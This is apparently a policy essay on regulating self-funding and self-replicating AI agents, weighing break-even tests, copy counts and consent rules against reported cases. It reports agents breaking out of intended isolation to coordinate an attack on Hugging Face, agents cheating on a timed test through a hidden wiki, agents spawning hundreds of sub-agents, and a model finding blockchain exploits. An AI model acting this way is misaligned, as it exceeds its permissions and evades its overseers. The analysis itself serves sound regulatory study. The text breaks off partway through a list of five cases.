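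Rare large losses can make a good record misleading. López de Prado describes a fund with an excellent two-year record but a tendency to lose heavily on occasion. Allowing for such losses reduces the probability that the fund's true performance was above zero from 98.2% to 91.3%, and the fund needs a third year of equally good results to bring that probability back above 95%. Even this correction works only if some of the losses have already happened. An agent that makes $2 on most days but has a 1% chance each day of losing $198 on refunds has an average surplus of zero, yet more than half of such agents would have no losing day in their first 60 days.

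The 271-day figure is also optimistic. An agent with a true surplus of $1 a day will average less than that in the records about half the time, so a regulator who waited 271 days would miss about half of these agents. The *Mean Difference Calculator* from Westpak, a testing laboratory, accounts for such misses by adding a second number to z. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator* gives an 80% chance of detection as the usual target, which would take 619 days to meet here.

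Real daily results may not be independent either. A customer who is happy on Monday may order again on Tuesday, and a suspended account earns nothing for a week. If each day's result had a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, and the correlation halved with each further day of separation, the 271 days would become 812. By then the agent would probably be using a different model at a different price, so the early records would be weak evidence about the agent the regulator is assessing.

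### Waiting while the copies multiply

In the growth model from the earlier section, a lineage doubles every 30 days. In 271 days it would double about nine times, turning one agent into about 500. A regulator that required 95% confidence from a single agent's accounts would reach it long after the time for early action.

However, copies also produce records. Ten copies with independent results produce 271 days of records in about 27 days. A lineage that starts with one agent and doubles every 30 days would produce that many in about 86 days, when it had only seven copies. This largely answers the objection that proof must come too late, provided the authority knows which agents are copies and has had access to their accounts from the start.

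The figure of 27 days for ten copies also depends on their results being independent, which is doubtful. Copies of one agent use the same model, make the same mistakes and may sell to the same customers. If the results of any two copies on the same day had a correlation of 0.3, ten copies would need about 100 days. Even a thousand copies would need 81 days, because they would tend to do badly on the same days.

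Testing many unrelated agents also means that some will pass by luck. If 10,000 agents all had a true surplus of zero, about 500 would meet the 95% standard. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) warns of a similar problem in investing, where someone who tries many strategies and reports the best one will overstate how good it is. A regulator could ask for stronger evidence from agents picked out by mass screening, but collecting it would take longer.

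### The hobby-loss rule

Section 183 of the US *Internal Revenue Code* distinguishes businesses from hobbies. An individual who runs an activity without aiming for profit generally can't use its losses to reduce tax on other income. But if the activity's income exceeds its deductions in at least three of five consecutive tax years, the law presumes that the person is aiming for profit, unless the tax authorities prove otherwise. For breeding, training, showing or racing horses, two years out of seven are enough. A taxpayer who has just started the activity can ask to postpone the decision until the end of the fifth year, or the seventh for horses.

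The rule is useful for a break-even law because a single windfall can't satisfy it. Suppose an agent costs $4 a day and earns nothing except $1,000 from selling one novelty. Over 150 days it makes a profit of $400, but only one of its five months is profitable, so a rule requiring three out of five would leave it below the threshold. But counting profitable periods doesn't account for the size of the profits or losses. A farm that makes $1 in each of three years and loses $10,000 in each of the other two qualifies for the presumption.

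The comparison fails because Section 183 concerns what a person is trying to do, while a break-even law concerns whether an agent can operate without its sponsor. The incentives are also opposite, since a taxpayer wants to look profitable and an agent's sponsor would want the agent to look unprofitable. The option to wait five years makes sense for a vineyard, but a lineage of agents that doubled every 30 days could double 60 times in that period.

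### The going-concern test

Whether a company is a going concern affects how its accounts are prepared. Under international accounting standards, managers treat the company as a going concern unless they intend to liquidate it or stop trading, or have no realistic alternative to doing so. The IFRS Foundation's *Going concern* (2025) explains that managers must look at least 12 months beyond the end of the reporting period. They consider current and expected profits, when loans fall due and possible sources of replacement funding. They must also take account of events up to the day they authorise the accounts, so if the company collapses before then, they cannot rely on its position at the end of the year.

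For an agent, looking ahead would catch changes that past accounts miss. An agent that covered its costs over the past year may have lost its only marketplace profile yesterday. The standard also requires managers who decide that a company is a going concern, but have serious doubts, to disclose any material uncertainties. A break-even law could similarly have a category for agents that might be self-funding.

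A company that loses money every month can pass the going-concern test if a bank or parent company will keep funding it. An agent with a committed sponsor would pass for the same reason, even though the break-even test is supposed to exclude such agents. A regulator would have to tell managers to ignore the sponsor's money, and would then be relying on forecasts from managers who benefit if those forecasts are pessimistic.

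### The two tests of insolvency

UK law defines company insolvency in terms of both flows and stocks. Under section 123 of the *Insolvency Act 1986*, a company counts as unable to pay its debts if it can't pay them as they fall due (the cash-flow test), or if its assets are worth less than its liabilities, including future and possible ones (the balance-sheet test). It also counts as unable to pay if a creditor serves a written demand for a debt of more than £750 and the company neglects it for three weeks. In any of these cases, a court may wind up the company but doesn't have to.

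The cash-flow test has no fixed period. In *BNY Corporate Trustee Services Limited and others v Eurosail-UK 2007-3BL PLC* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that it covers debts falling due in the "reasonably near future", which depends on the company's business. Beyond that, the court thought, a cash-flow test becomes completely speculative, and comparing assets with liabilities is the only sensible approach. Eurosail might not have had to repay the notes it had issued until 2045, too far ahead for anyone to forecast its cash.

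An earlier case shows why the judges also consider debts that are not yet due. Cheyne Finance had invested heavily in mortgage-backed securities and collapsed in the 2007 credit crunch. According to an earlier judgment, *Cheyne Finance Plc, Re*, its receivers had enough cash to pay senior debts only until early November, although they believed its assets were then worth enough to pay every creditor. Burrow (2008), in *Testing insolvency*, quotes the court's later warning that considering only debts due now can lead a court to mistake a brief shortage of cash for insolvency. It can also lead a court to miss a company that is certain to fail but can keep paying its debts for weeks or months. Burrow complains that the decision does not make clear how far ahead to look.

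An agent with savings and steady losses resembles the company that is certain to fail. But the legal tests exist to protect creditors, and an agent that pays in advance may have none. It can spend its last dollar on a day's hosting and stop the next morning owing nothing. An agent with a large gift in its wallet and no customers would easily pass both insolvency tests. Solvency is therefore a poor substitute for self-funding, though the Supreme Court's reason for limiting cash-flow forecasts applies equally to agents.

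### Short and long windows

A statute could base the test on total revenue and costs over a fixed window, without requiring statistical confidence. The table applies this rule to the batch-selling agent, which has an average surplus of $1 a day, and to another agent that has the same costs but sells fewer batches and loses $1 a day on average.

| Window | Self-funding agent fails by bad luck | Loss-making agent passes by good luck | Size of a lineage that doubles every 30 days |
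|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 80% | 12% | 1 |
| 30 days | 26% | 29% | 2 |
| 90 days | 18% | 12% | 8 |
| 365 days | 3% | 1% | About 4,500 |

A one-day window is too short to be useful, and a year is far too long if the lineage is growing. With a 30-day window, errors build up when a regulator repeats the test. If one profitable month put an agent over the threshold permanently, the loss-making agent would have a 98% chance of crossing it within a year. Requiring three profitable months out of five would cut its chance to about 15% for each five-month period, but requiring an overall profit across the same 150 days would cut it to about 9%.

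A 90-day total, recalculated every day, seems a reasonable compromise if the consequence is mild, such as having to register the agent. Errors of 12% and 18% would make it hard to justify deleting someone's agent on this evidence alone. The legislature could borrow the hobby-loss rule's structure and presume that an agent over the threshold is self-funding unless its sponsor shows otherwise. The regulator would then not have to wait 271 days, but more sponsors of loss-making agents would have to defend themselves.

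However long the window is, an agent's record must carry over to its copies. Otherwise, an agent that moved to a new copy every 60 days would never complete a 90-day window.

### Forecasts and runway limits

Under a forward-looking test, an agent would meet the threshold if it were likely to cover its costs over the next few months. The test could apply to an agent as soon as its model provider halved its prices, whereas a 90-day total would take weeks to reflect the change. It could also stop applying to an agent that has lost its main customer. But forecasts depend on guesses about demand, and the sponsor usually knows more about demand than the regulator does. A modest version would recalculate the last 90 days' costs at today's prices, which requires no guess about future customers.

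Alternatively, the law could limit an agent's runway, which is how long its savings would last given its income and costs. This would catch agents that live on gifts, as well as the agent described earlier that earned $3.90 a day and had $100, enough for 1,000 days. Near break-even, however, small errors in measuring income can change the runway greatly. If that agent actually earned $3.60 a day, its runway would be only 250 days.

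A limit in days would also reward copying. Suppose the law allowed an agent to hold enough money for 90 days, and an agent with no revenue had $1,200, enough for 300 days at $4 a day. It could comply by spending $270 on nine copies at $30 each. The ten agents would then share $930 and cost $40 a day, so their money would last 23 days. A dollar limit on the whole lineage's savings avoids this. If the limit were $360, one agent's costs for 90 days, the lineage would still exceed it after copying. A harmless project whose sponsor had paid for a year in advance would also exceed it.

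## What agents earned and spent in 2025 and 2026

No published account from 2025 or 2026 appears to show an agent covering its own costs at list price for 90 days. Most accounts give only income or only costs, so nobody could apply the break-even test to them. Every figure in the table comes from an agent, its owner or the company behind it, and nobody independent seems to have checked any of them.

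| Case | Income | Costs and who paid | Length | Human help | Copies | Who vouches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conway's Automaton, all agents | No total | No total; founder loaded server credits | From February 2026 | Creators write instructions and can add funds | "Thousands" of agents; number of copies unknown | Founder |
| Fortune Cat, on Conway Cloud | No total | No total; $7.61 left | 230 hours | Not stated | 371, all ended | The agent's post |
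| iLands, all agents | No total | Users buy about 80% of credits | From July 2026 | Users create agents and add credits | None reported | Founders |
| Pip, on iLands | $70, with $56 due | Not given in dollars | About two weeks | A recipient publicised its email | None reported | iLands |
| Yun, on iLands | No orders | Not given | 26 days | Not stated | None reported | The agent's email |
| Project Vend, first phase | Shop lost over $200 | Anthropic | About a month | People restocked the shop | None | Anthropic |
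| samiopenlife | $50 | About $2,370, from a daily budget | 79 days | Not stated | None reported | The agent's blog |
| Running Unattended | $0 | $100 card, unspent; inference not in the accounts | 2 days of 60 | Owner opened the accounts | None reported | The agent's log |
| Tenner | None reported | Operator supplied server, model and $4.75 | 20 hours | Operator set the task | None reported | The agent's email |
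| Experiment on X | About $5 | Owner's subscription and cloud account | 30 hours | Owner wrote the software and the prompt | About 40 sub-agents | Owner |

The table leaves out Truth Terminal, whose money was mostly donated, and the simulated server fleet, whose income came from the researchers.

### Conway's Automaton

Sigil Wen, the founder of Conway Research, announced the Automaton on X on 17 February 2026. Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* quotes his claim to have built "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". Anyone can download the software and start an agent. Conway Research gives it four levels of operation, which depend on the balance in its account:

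- **Normal:** the agent uses the most capable models and wakes up often to look for work.
- **Low compute:** it switches to a cheaper model, wakes up less often and drops non-essential tasks.
- **Critical:** it uses as little inference as possible and looks for any source of revenue.
- **Dead:** the balance is zero and the agent stops.

The levels depend on savings, so they don't show whether an agent is self-funding. An agent that earned $5 a day and spent $4, but had only 50 cents saved, could be running on the cheaper model. Conway Research also mentions no minimum income in its description of how agents replicate.

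In an interview two days after the announcement, summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of Automatons were running and regularly checking for new versions of the software. He was loading server credits $1,000 at a time, which the agents used up within minutes, and he had maxed out his personal credit cards trying to keep up. On this evidence, Wen was funding many of the agents, though some may have paid him back without the summary mentioning it.

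Wen was vague about revenue. He said that agents that had found a way to profit, for example on prediction markets (sites where people bet on future events), had no reason to advertise it. He also expected most agents to fail and a few to do very well. He may be right, but the number of agents checking for updates shows only how many are running, not how many make money.

*Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Bankless, says agents already had wallets and ways to pay for online services before Wen added Conway Cloud. Conway Cloud sells servers and inference for cryptocurrency without an account or an identity check. Bankless thought nobody had yet verified that this worked at any meaningful scale. No independent count of Automatons that earn more than they spend seems to have appeared since.

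Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objected to the project's whole direction. According to Bankless, he argued that Ethereum should provide guardrails for AI, and that it is a mistake to build agents that "lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI". People find an agent's mistakes later when it runs longer before anyone checks its work. Nader Dabit, a software developer, replied that cryptocurrency has always advanced through odd experiments.

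Buterin's criticism applies whether or not the agents make money. An Automaton funded by a gift can go unsupervised for just as long as a profitable one with the same savings. His argument is a good reason to require supervision, but not a reason to start it at break-even.

In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Tiphis writes as Fortune Cat, an agent on Conway Cloud, and reports more than 230 hours of operation and a remaining balance of about $7.61. The post lists four "revenue models that actually work", including tips for articles and paid research, but gives no revenue for any of them, so the balance could be what was left of a gift.

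Fortune Cat also claims to have created 371 child agents, about one every 37 minutes, all of which had ended. They were temporary workers limited to four hours per task, and many failed because they hit network faults or ran out of credit. This looks more like scaling than reproduction, in Qu and colleagues' terms. But if the claim is true, an agent with a few dollars and no known profit made hundreds of copies in under ten days.

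### iLands

iLands is a platform where people can create agents without programming, by choosing a name, an avatar and a personality. It launched on 27 July 2026 and showed more than 81,000 active agents by 25 September, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026). Each agent runs on credits, which iLands calls tokens. When the credits run out, the agent goes dormant and keeps its memory until it receives more. Its user can buy credits, or the agent can earn them by selling services.

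Kaixin Tang, the platform's founder, told the scientific journal *Nature* that users still bought about 80% of the agents' credits, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. This is the most useful figure because it covers all the agents together, whereas most others concern a single agent that attracted attention.

If Tang is right, the agents' earnings paid for at most a fifth of what they used. The real share may be smaller, because agents start with credits they didn't earn and can hire one another, which brings in no outside money.

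A few agents could still do much better than the average. The best-known candidate is Pip. On 9 September, when it was 12 days old, it emailed Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge who also works for Google DeepMind, to ask for small paid jobs. Newmoney, a Greek business site, says Pip told him it had enough credits for about two and a half months. Shevlin posted the email on X, where it spread widely.

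According to iLands, Pip then got a $20 job from someone who had seen the post and, a day later, $50 for describing what it is like to be an AI agent. A1.ro's *Un agent AI de doar 12 zile și-a căutat singur de muncă* gives the total as $70 in 48 hours, with another $56 due. Newmoney attributes the $50 to another X user, but the Czech technology site SMARTmania says Shevlin paid it himself, and Diena.lt's *DI agentas savarankiškai kreipėsi į Kembridžo profesorių, ieškodamas mokamo darbo* says he commissioned the text.

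Either way, the payment is revenue, since Shevlin had no control over the agent. But Pip's costs are known only as a runway in months, so nobody outside iLands can work out how long $70 would keep it running. The money would last ten weeks if Pip cost $1 a day, but less than four days if it cost $20 a day.

Yun, another iLands agent, had a more ordinary record. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an email in which Yun reported no orders for its listed service in 26 days. It had also spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 outside the platform. If Yun cost $4 a day to run, like the agent that writes product descriptions, those 26 days would have cost $104, and it would have needed six $20 jobs to cover them.

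Low demand seems to be the main problem. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) describes more than a dozen offers that its writer, a freelance researcher, received from agents in three days. Most were offers to do his research for about $25. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) lists offers to describe street-view images and to explain what an AI agent is. Many of the agents that wrote to Koebler mentioned that they weren't making any money, and one pitched this as a news story.

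The agents also compete for the same few customers. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails from iLands agents in a week. Most asked for money, and he answered none. In the growth model, copies stop multiplying once they have to share customers, and these agents seem to have reached that stage with very few customers.

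Tang apologised to Sebo and said that iLands was considering limits on how many messages agents could send. Such a limit could sharply cut the income of an agent that finds work by emailing strangers. iLands therefore has some control over what its agents earn, in addition to selling them credits.

### A shop, a simulation and a freelance test

Most iLands agents have trouble finding buyers. Anthropic's Project Vend tested whether an agent that already had buyers could make money. In spring 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office, choosing the stock, setting prices and talking to customers. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, supplied people to restock the shop. In about a month, the value of the business fell from $1,000 to less than $800. The model gave too many discounts and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them.

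The shop's second phase, which used newer models, went better, and Anthropic reported that weeks with a loss had become rare. But the profit counts as a surplus in the break-even sense only if the shop's costs include inference and the labor of the people who stock the shelves. The customers paid real money, but most were Anthropic staff who wanted the shop to succeed. An independent agent couldn't count on having such customers or on a company giving it a shop.

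Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and manages a vending machine. A program decides what the simulated customers buy, so a model can finish with several times its starting money without selling anything to a real person. It is a good test of whether a model can keep track of stock and prices for months, but not of whether people would choose to buy from an agent.

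Freelance work has fewer physical complications. The Remote Labor Index gives agents projects from real freelance marketplaces, such as animation and architectural design, and checks whether the results meet professional standards. Qu and colleagues report that agents succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index launched in 2025. That score predates every model released in 2026, so it doesn't indicate what current agents can do.

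A higher score on the index would also not settle whether an agent can support itself. Agents in the index are given projects that someone has already chosen, whereas an agent that has to support itself must first persuade a client to hire it. Qu and colleagues criticize benchmarks for rarely measuring revenue and costs together. An agent can do a $50 job well and still lose money if it spends $60 on inference.

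### Small diaries

The samiopenlife blog is unusual in reporting both an agent's costs and its earnings. It reports that the agent spent about $2,370 over 79 days and earned $50, roughly 2% of its costs. The $50 came from a single contract in the second week, to build a bot for a client. After that, a marketplace for agents rejected every bid the agent made, and a listing on another site brought no work.

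The $2,370 cost is exactly the agent's $30 daily budget multiplied by 79 days, so it may be the total allowance rather than the sum of actual bills. The owner might have paid much less if the inference came from a flat subscription, and the bill at list price could have been higher or lower.

Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* describes a business whose AI operator has $100 and 60 days to earn $10,000. A person opened the accounts and supplied a prepaid card. At the end of the second day, the log showed 24 visitors, no sales and no spending. By then the agent had written several articles and answered people on social media, so somebody must have been paying for inference that the log left out. Two days are far too few to judge the business, but if the log keeps leaving out this cost, it could show a profit after one $39 sale.

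The log also mentions another AI business that had been selling similar products for about 200 days and still showed no revenue.

Agents can fail to earn money for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier published an email from an agent called Tenner. Its operator had given it a server, an inference budget, a wallet containing $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that money into $10. After 20 hours, Tenner reported that other obstacles had always stopped it before an identity check could. Several sites blocked it with anti-bot puzzles or rejected its IP address. Payment services and freelance marketplaces took two days to pay out, which was longer than it had.

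The agent found a marketplace that would accept a new wallet with no identity check, but the only job there that would pay in time required a stake of $13.27 for a prize of $10.50. Readers asked whether a person might have written the email, and Schneier, a security expert, acknowledged that this was possible. The two-day wait for payment would matter much less to an agent with a month to run, but that agent would still face the blocks on new accounts, which sellers with established accounts don't.

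In an experiment posted on X, a developer called Vechen told several AI models that their owner had died and that they needed nobody's permission, according to the South Korean news site OhmyNews. One of them, Gemini 4 Neon, checked the bank balance and when its subscription would end. It then opened a cryptocurrency wallet and put about 40 sub-agents to work. They entered online contests for AI, including one for a very small chess program, and won about $5 in 30 hours.

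That is $4 a day, which would be enough for the agent that writes product descriptions but probably not for this one. At the Opus 5.5 price, $5 buys 250,000 output tokens, or about 6,000 for each of the 40 sub-agents, with nothing left for input. The owner's subscription and cloud account covered the actual cost. Vechen concluded that the model no longer needs humans, but it was running on software he had written to let agents schedule their own work and change their own code.

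It is also unclear how the experiment ended. OhmyNews reports that the agent stopped working when Vechen cut off its internet and cloud access. But in the English quotation in the same article, he cut them off and "none of it worked", which could mean that he failed to stop it. The ambiguity matters because a self-funding agent that could survive losing its host would be much more serious than one that won $5.

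### Income from novelty

Several of these agents were selling accounts of their own existence or operation. Pip earned $50 for describing its existence. The samiopenlife blog offers a $5 collection of essays about AI identity and memory, and Running Unattended sells a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. Dutch AI Agency's *Field notes & long-form* describes a group of agents that started with €100 and now sells a manual on how its members share a wallet. The Fortune Cat post ends with a request for tips.

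Income of this kind counts as revenue under the definition proposed earlier, but it is a poor guide to what the next agent will earn, because publicity inflates it. Publicity brings in customers who wouldn't otherwise have known about the agent, as Shevlin's post did for Pip. It also creates something to sell, because people will pay for the first autobiography by an AI agent, and perhaps the tenth, but probably not the thousandth.

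Suppose Pip cost $4 a day to run and earned nothing after its first $70. It would have a surplus of $62 after the two days that made it famous and $14 after 14 days, but a loss of $50 after 30 days. People who read only the news reports would see just the first two days, since journalists rarely return to an agent that has stopped getting orders.

Novelty matters even more when an agent replicates. A product description is worth about the same to a shop whichever copy writes it. But if an agent earns money by being unusual, each copy makes it less unusual, so the first copy's surplus doesn't show whether the others could cover their costs. Truth Terminal also benefited from novelty, on a much larger scale.

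### The nearest approaches to break-even

The agent that reportedly made $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts may have come closest to funding itself. It earned about 10 cents a post. At the Opus 4 price of $75 per million output tokens, 10 cents bought about 1,300 tokens, enough for a post of roughly 900 words with nothing left for input. A much cheaper model could have written the same post for about a cent. Depending on which model it used, the agent could have made a large surplus that week or a small loss.

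However, one week's income is weak evidence of what an agent will earn the next week, because publishing platforms can stop paying for automated posts, remove them or ban the agent, as happened to samiopenlife. The report cited by Qu and colleagues covers earnings. Showing a lasting surplus would also require data on costs and several more months of income.

An agent might earn more by stealing than by writing. In a simulation by Anthropic, GPT-5 found flaws in blockchain programs that would have let it take $3,694, at a cost of $3,476 in inference. The margin was only $218, but inference has since become cheaper and models have improved, so the margin could now be wider. An agent that supported itself this way would also have good reason not to make its activities public.

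These accounts are good evidence that an agent launched without customers usually fails to find enough of them to break even, but they don't show that sustained break-even is impossible. Many of the agents ran for days or weeks, often with an unfamiliar name, a new account and no past customers, and most human businesses would also lose money under those conditions. The longest record in the table with both income and costs, samiopenlife, covers 79 days, which is shorter than the 90-day window suggested earlier.

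### Agents that nobody reports

Almost all of these cases became public because someone wanted them to. Wen was promoting his software, iLands its platform, and several agents published diaries to attract buyers. An owner whose agent earns $5 a day writing product descriptions has nothing to gain from publicity, which may attract competitors. Wen's explanation for not naming the profitable Automatons is convenient for him, but human traders keep successful methods secret for the same reason.

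A break-even law would give owners another reason to stay silent about their agents, as would any crime an agent committed. The cases that matter most to a regulator are therefore the least likely to become public, and the public record probably over-represents agents that fail in entertaining ways.

There is also direct evidence that large groups of agents can escape notice. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) follows up a Reuters report on thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, that had used an abandoned German wiki to exchange answers to a timed test. Within hours of the report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher who had asked his own agent to search for similar traces, was sharing other sites where agents had posted. These agents were cheating on a test, not earning money, but they had been active on public websites without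 anyone reporting it.

The published cases are also too few to reveal rare successes. If one in every thousand of the about 80,000 active iLands agents covered its costs, the platform would have 80 self-funding agents. Journalists who checked the accounts of ten agents picked at random would have about a 1% chance of finding at least one of them.

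## Counting copies as the alternative test

A law against dangerous replication could ignore money and limit how many copies of an agent may run at once. This copy-counting test would cover agents that depend on gifts or stolen computing, and it would not require anyone to value donated tokens. However, the law would have to define a copy, and two reasonable definitions can give counts for the same system that differ by a factor of 250.

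### Five things a copy could be

The most literal way to copy a model is to put its weights, the file of numbers it learned in training, on a new machine. But the file does nothing until a program loads it, so a law could count running processes instead. It could also count conversations, since the model works from a different text in each one, or sub-agents, the helpers an agent starts when it splits up a task. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on telling agents apart, cites Kimi K2.5, a model whose developer says it can direct up to 100 sub-agents at once.

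The last candidate is an agent's memory and instructions, run on someone else's model. If the agent that writes product descriptions buys inference from a provider, it can copy its notes, customer list and wallet key to a second server and have that server call the same provider. There are then two working agents, although the model's weights never left the provider's data centre.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* defines self-replication strictly. An agent must deploy "a complete, functional replica of itself" on other machines or clusters without human supervision, by copying its weights, its application code and the software environment they run in. This excludes conversations, sub-agents and extra processes on the same machine. Weights on a new machine count only if the agent put them there itself and the copy works.

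The definition also leaves out copies of an agent's memory and instructions that run on someone else's model, which is a serious gap. Most agents built on closed models such as Claude or GPT never have access to the weights, so they would have to steal them to replicate in this sense. The agent that writes product descriptions could set up a hundred servers, each with its own customers and wallet, without replicating under this definition.

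An experiment in the same technical report suggests that some of an agent's caution can be passed to agents running on other models by copying its instructions, without copying the weights. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrote the file that holds its core instructions. The researchers gave this file to agents running on other models and tested them with 30 web pages containing hidden instructions meant to hijack them. An agent running on Qwen3-32B fell for 16 of the 30 with its original file and 10 with the new one. Thirty pages is a small test, however, and two of the four models improved by only one page.

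The researchers' replication test is looser than their definition. It counts any new instance of the agent's service, even within the same cluster, and separately records whether the agent set up a new deployment that could outlast the original. A Mistral model started new instances in every run but never set up a separate deployment, so its replication rate was 100% by the first measure and 0% by the second. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to run more than three instances in 80% of runs, which the researchers class as overuse, but set up a separate deployment in only 20%. These models date from 2025, so the results are more useful for comparing definitions than for judging what current models can do.

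### Counting one system

Suppose a company runs one model on eight servers, with one process on each. The servers are handling 500 conversations, each with a different customer's agent that keeps its own memory and instructions. Those conversations have started 2,000 sub-agents.

| What counts as a copy | Count |
|---|---|
| Weights on a machine | 8 |
| A running model process | 8 |
| A conversation | 500 |
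| A sub-agent | 2,000 |
| Memory and instructions on someone else's model | 500 |
| The definition in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* | 0 |

The last count is zero because the company's engineers, not an agent, put the weights on the servers. If the law allowed up to 1,000 copies, the company would break it only if sub-agents counted as copies.

Even these numbers depend on assumptions about what counts as a copy. If the customers wrote their own instructions, their 500 agents are different agents that share a model. If they all installed the same popular agent, there are 500 copies of it, or 499 copies and an original. Arbel and colleagues point out that when someone duplicates an agent completely, it may be unclear which one is the original. A law can avoid this problem by limiting the total number running rather than exempting an original.

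The number of sub-agents also depends on whether the count covers a single moment or a period of time. If each one lasts six minutes and 2,000 are running at any moment, the system starts 20,000 an hour, or 480,000 a day. A limit on copies running at once would therefore treat this company very differently from a limit on copies ever made.

Counting machines is easier but doesn't identify agents. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, explains in a post on how chatbots work that a provider spreads requests over a set of identical servers. Each message in a conversation may go to a different server. If the company in the example assigned messages at random, a ten-message conversation would use about six of the eight servers. Each server also works on many conversations almost simultaneously, so someone who seized one server would find pieces of many agents.

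The philosopher Derek Shiller (2025) argues in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* that the underlying problem may have no clear answer. He considers clusters of processors that interweave the computations for many chats. He supposes that each computation would produce a conscious mind if it ran alone, and asks how many minds there are when the computations are mixed together. One view is that the cluster could contain many minds, and another is that it could contain at most one. Shiller finds both views coherent and sees no clear way to choose between them.

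A legislature can choose a unit for counting copies without knowing how many minds a cluster contains, just as company law works without a theory of what a company really is. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, chooses a unit for forecasting by counting the roles that AI systems play for their users. If one model on one cluster acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people, he counts a hundred. This is sensible for forecasting, but a replication law that used the same unit would count a chatbot as replicating whenever it gained users.

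The choice of unit also matters more to a legislature than to a forecaster. Caviola and Saad (2025) struggled to find a suitable way of counting individuals when they surveyed experts about future AI minds for *Futures with Digital Minds*, but they decided that most answers probably wouldn't depend much on the choice. Under a legal limit of 1,000, however, the company in the example is either well within the law or at twice the limit, depending on the unit.

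Shiller mentions measuring the total amount of computation instead, which avoids the problem of identity. A law could cap the computation a lineage uses. The eight servers would then have the same total however anyone divided up the agents on them. But a large business and a large runaway lineage could also have the same total, and agents could multiply under the cap by switching to smaller models.

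Arbel and colleagues think the law should group agents by their goals, because a penalty deters an agent only if it sets back those goals. They propose a registered entity, the "A-corp", owned by humans and run by AIs. It would hold money and computing resources, and AIs could act for it only with its digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have good reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, so each A-corp should come to behave like a single agent. A regulator could then count A-corps instead of processes. This might work well for businesses, but an agent trying to spread unnoticed would be unlikely to register an A-corp.

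### Harmless thousands and a harmful 700

Running a large number of agents can be ordinary. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them to test their cyber skills, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what some of these agents had done.

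About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the attackers were at most 3.5% of them. The figures are approximate because METR's data missed a small part of the activity and its investigators relied heavily on AI to read the records.

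The agents did not need to earn anything, because OpenAI was running them. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them. A break-even test would have classified these hundreds of agents as safe because they had costs and no revenue.

A limit of 10,000 copies would have applied from the start, but only because the test was large. It would have applied even if every agent had behaved perfectly. A limit on copies of each model might have been harder to reach because OpenAI used several models.

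The group also grew without any agent copying itself. More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of its first message, and many others joined as OpenAI launched new batches. Some agents with the same task formed teams with what they called their "exact duplicates", which doesn't quite match any of the definitions of a copy above. Recruiting an existing agent is not replication under any of these definitions, so a law about replication is a poor way to prevent this kind of attack.

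### The Beijing rule on consent

A rule that requires human consent to copying can be applied without setting a maximum number of copies or examining an agent's finances. In March 2024, scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao met in Beijing for the second International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS). Its *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls for a ban on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance".

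This rule's main advantage is that it can apply to the first copy, so a regulator doesn't have to wait for 90 days of accounts or for the hundredth server. The rule also covers new systems of similar or greater ability, so an agent couldn't get around it by changing a few weights or moving its instructions to a different model.

Read literally, the rule is much stricter than a ban on unauthorised copying. It covers what a system can do, so a model could break it without making a copy. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), likewise describes a ban on developing systems that can replicate autonomously. Existing models can start a separate copy of themselves on the same machine, so some may already break the rule. The rule also requires a human to assist with copying, which would seem to prohibit a coding agent that has permission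 to start its own sub-agents.

The World Economic Forum (2025) gives a milder version, listing "unauthorized self-replication" among behaviours that AI systems should avoid. This would permit any copying that had been approved. But as with any exemption for authorised copying, a sponsor could approve every future copy in advance and then disappear.

Requiring approval for each copy would prevent that, but it would be unworkable for the system with 480,000 sub-agents a day, because its operator would have to approve more than five every second. A reasonable compromise is a permit that sets how many copies may run, how much they may spend and when they must stop. This would bring back a numerical limit, but the sponsor would choose it for a particular job.

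The consent rule also needs a definition of a copy. If every conversation counts as a copy, a chatbot company needs permission each time a user starts one. But the agent that writes product descriptions can spread to a hundred servers without permission if only copies of the weights count.

### Five cases

To compare the tests, suppose the break-even test uses a lineage's accounts for the past 90 days, at list price. The copy-counting test applies when more than 100 agents from one lineage are running, each with its own task and memory. The consent rule accepts approval given in advance. Apart from the Hugging Face attack, the cases are invented:

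- A company runs 500 customer-service agents. Each makes a surplus of $1 a day, and the company can shut them all down.
- A lone bot makes $1 a day, keeps its money in its own wallet, and has never copied itself.
- A lineage of 300 agents is spreading across many hosts. Each agent loses $1 a day, which a supporter makes up. The supporter told the first agent to copy itself freely and can no longer shut the lineage down.
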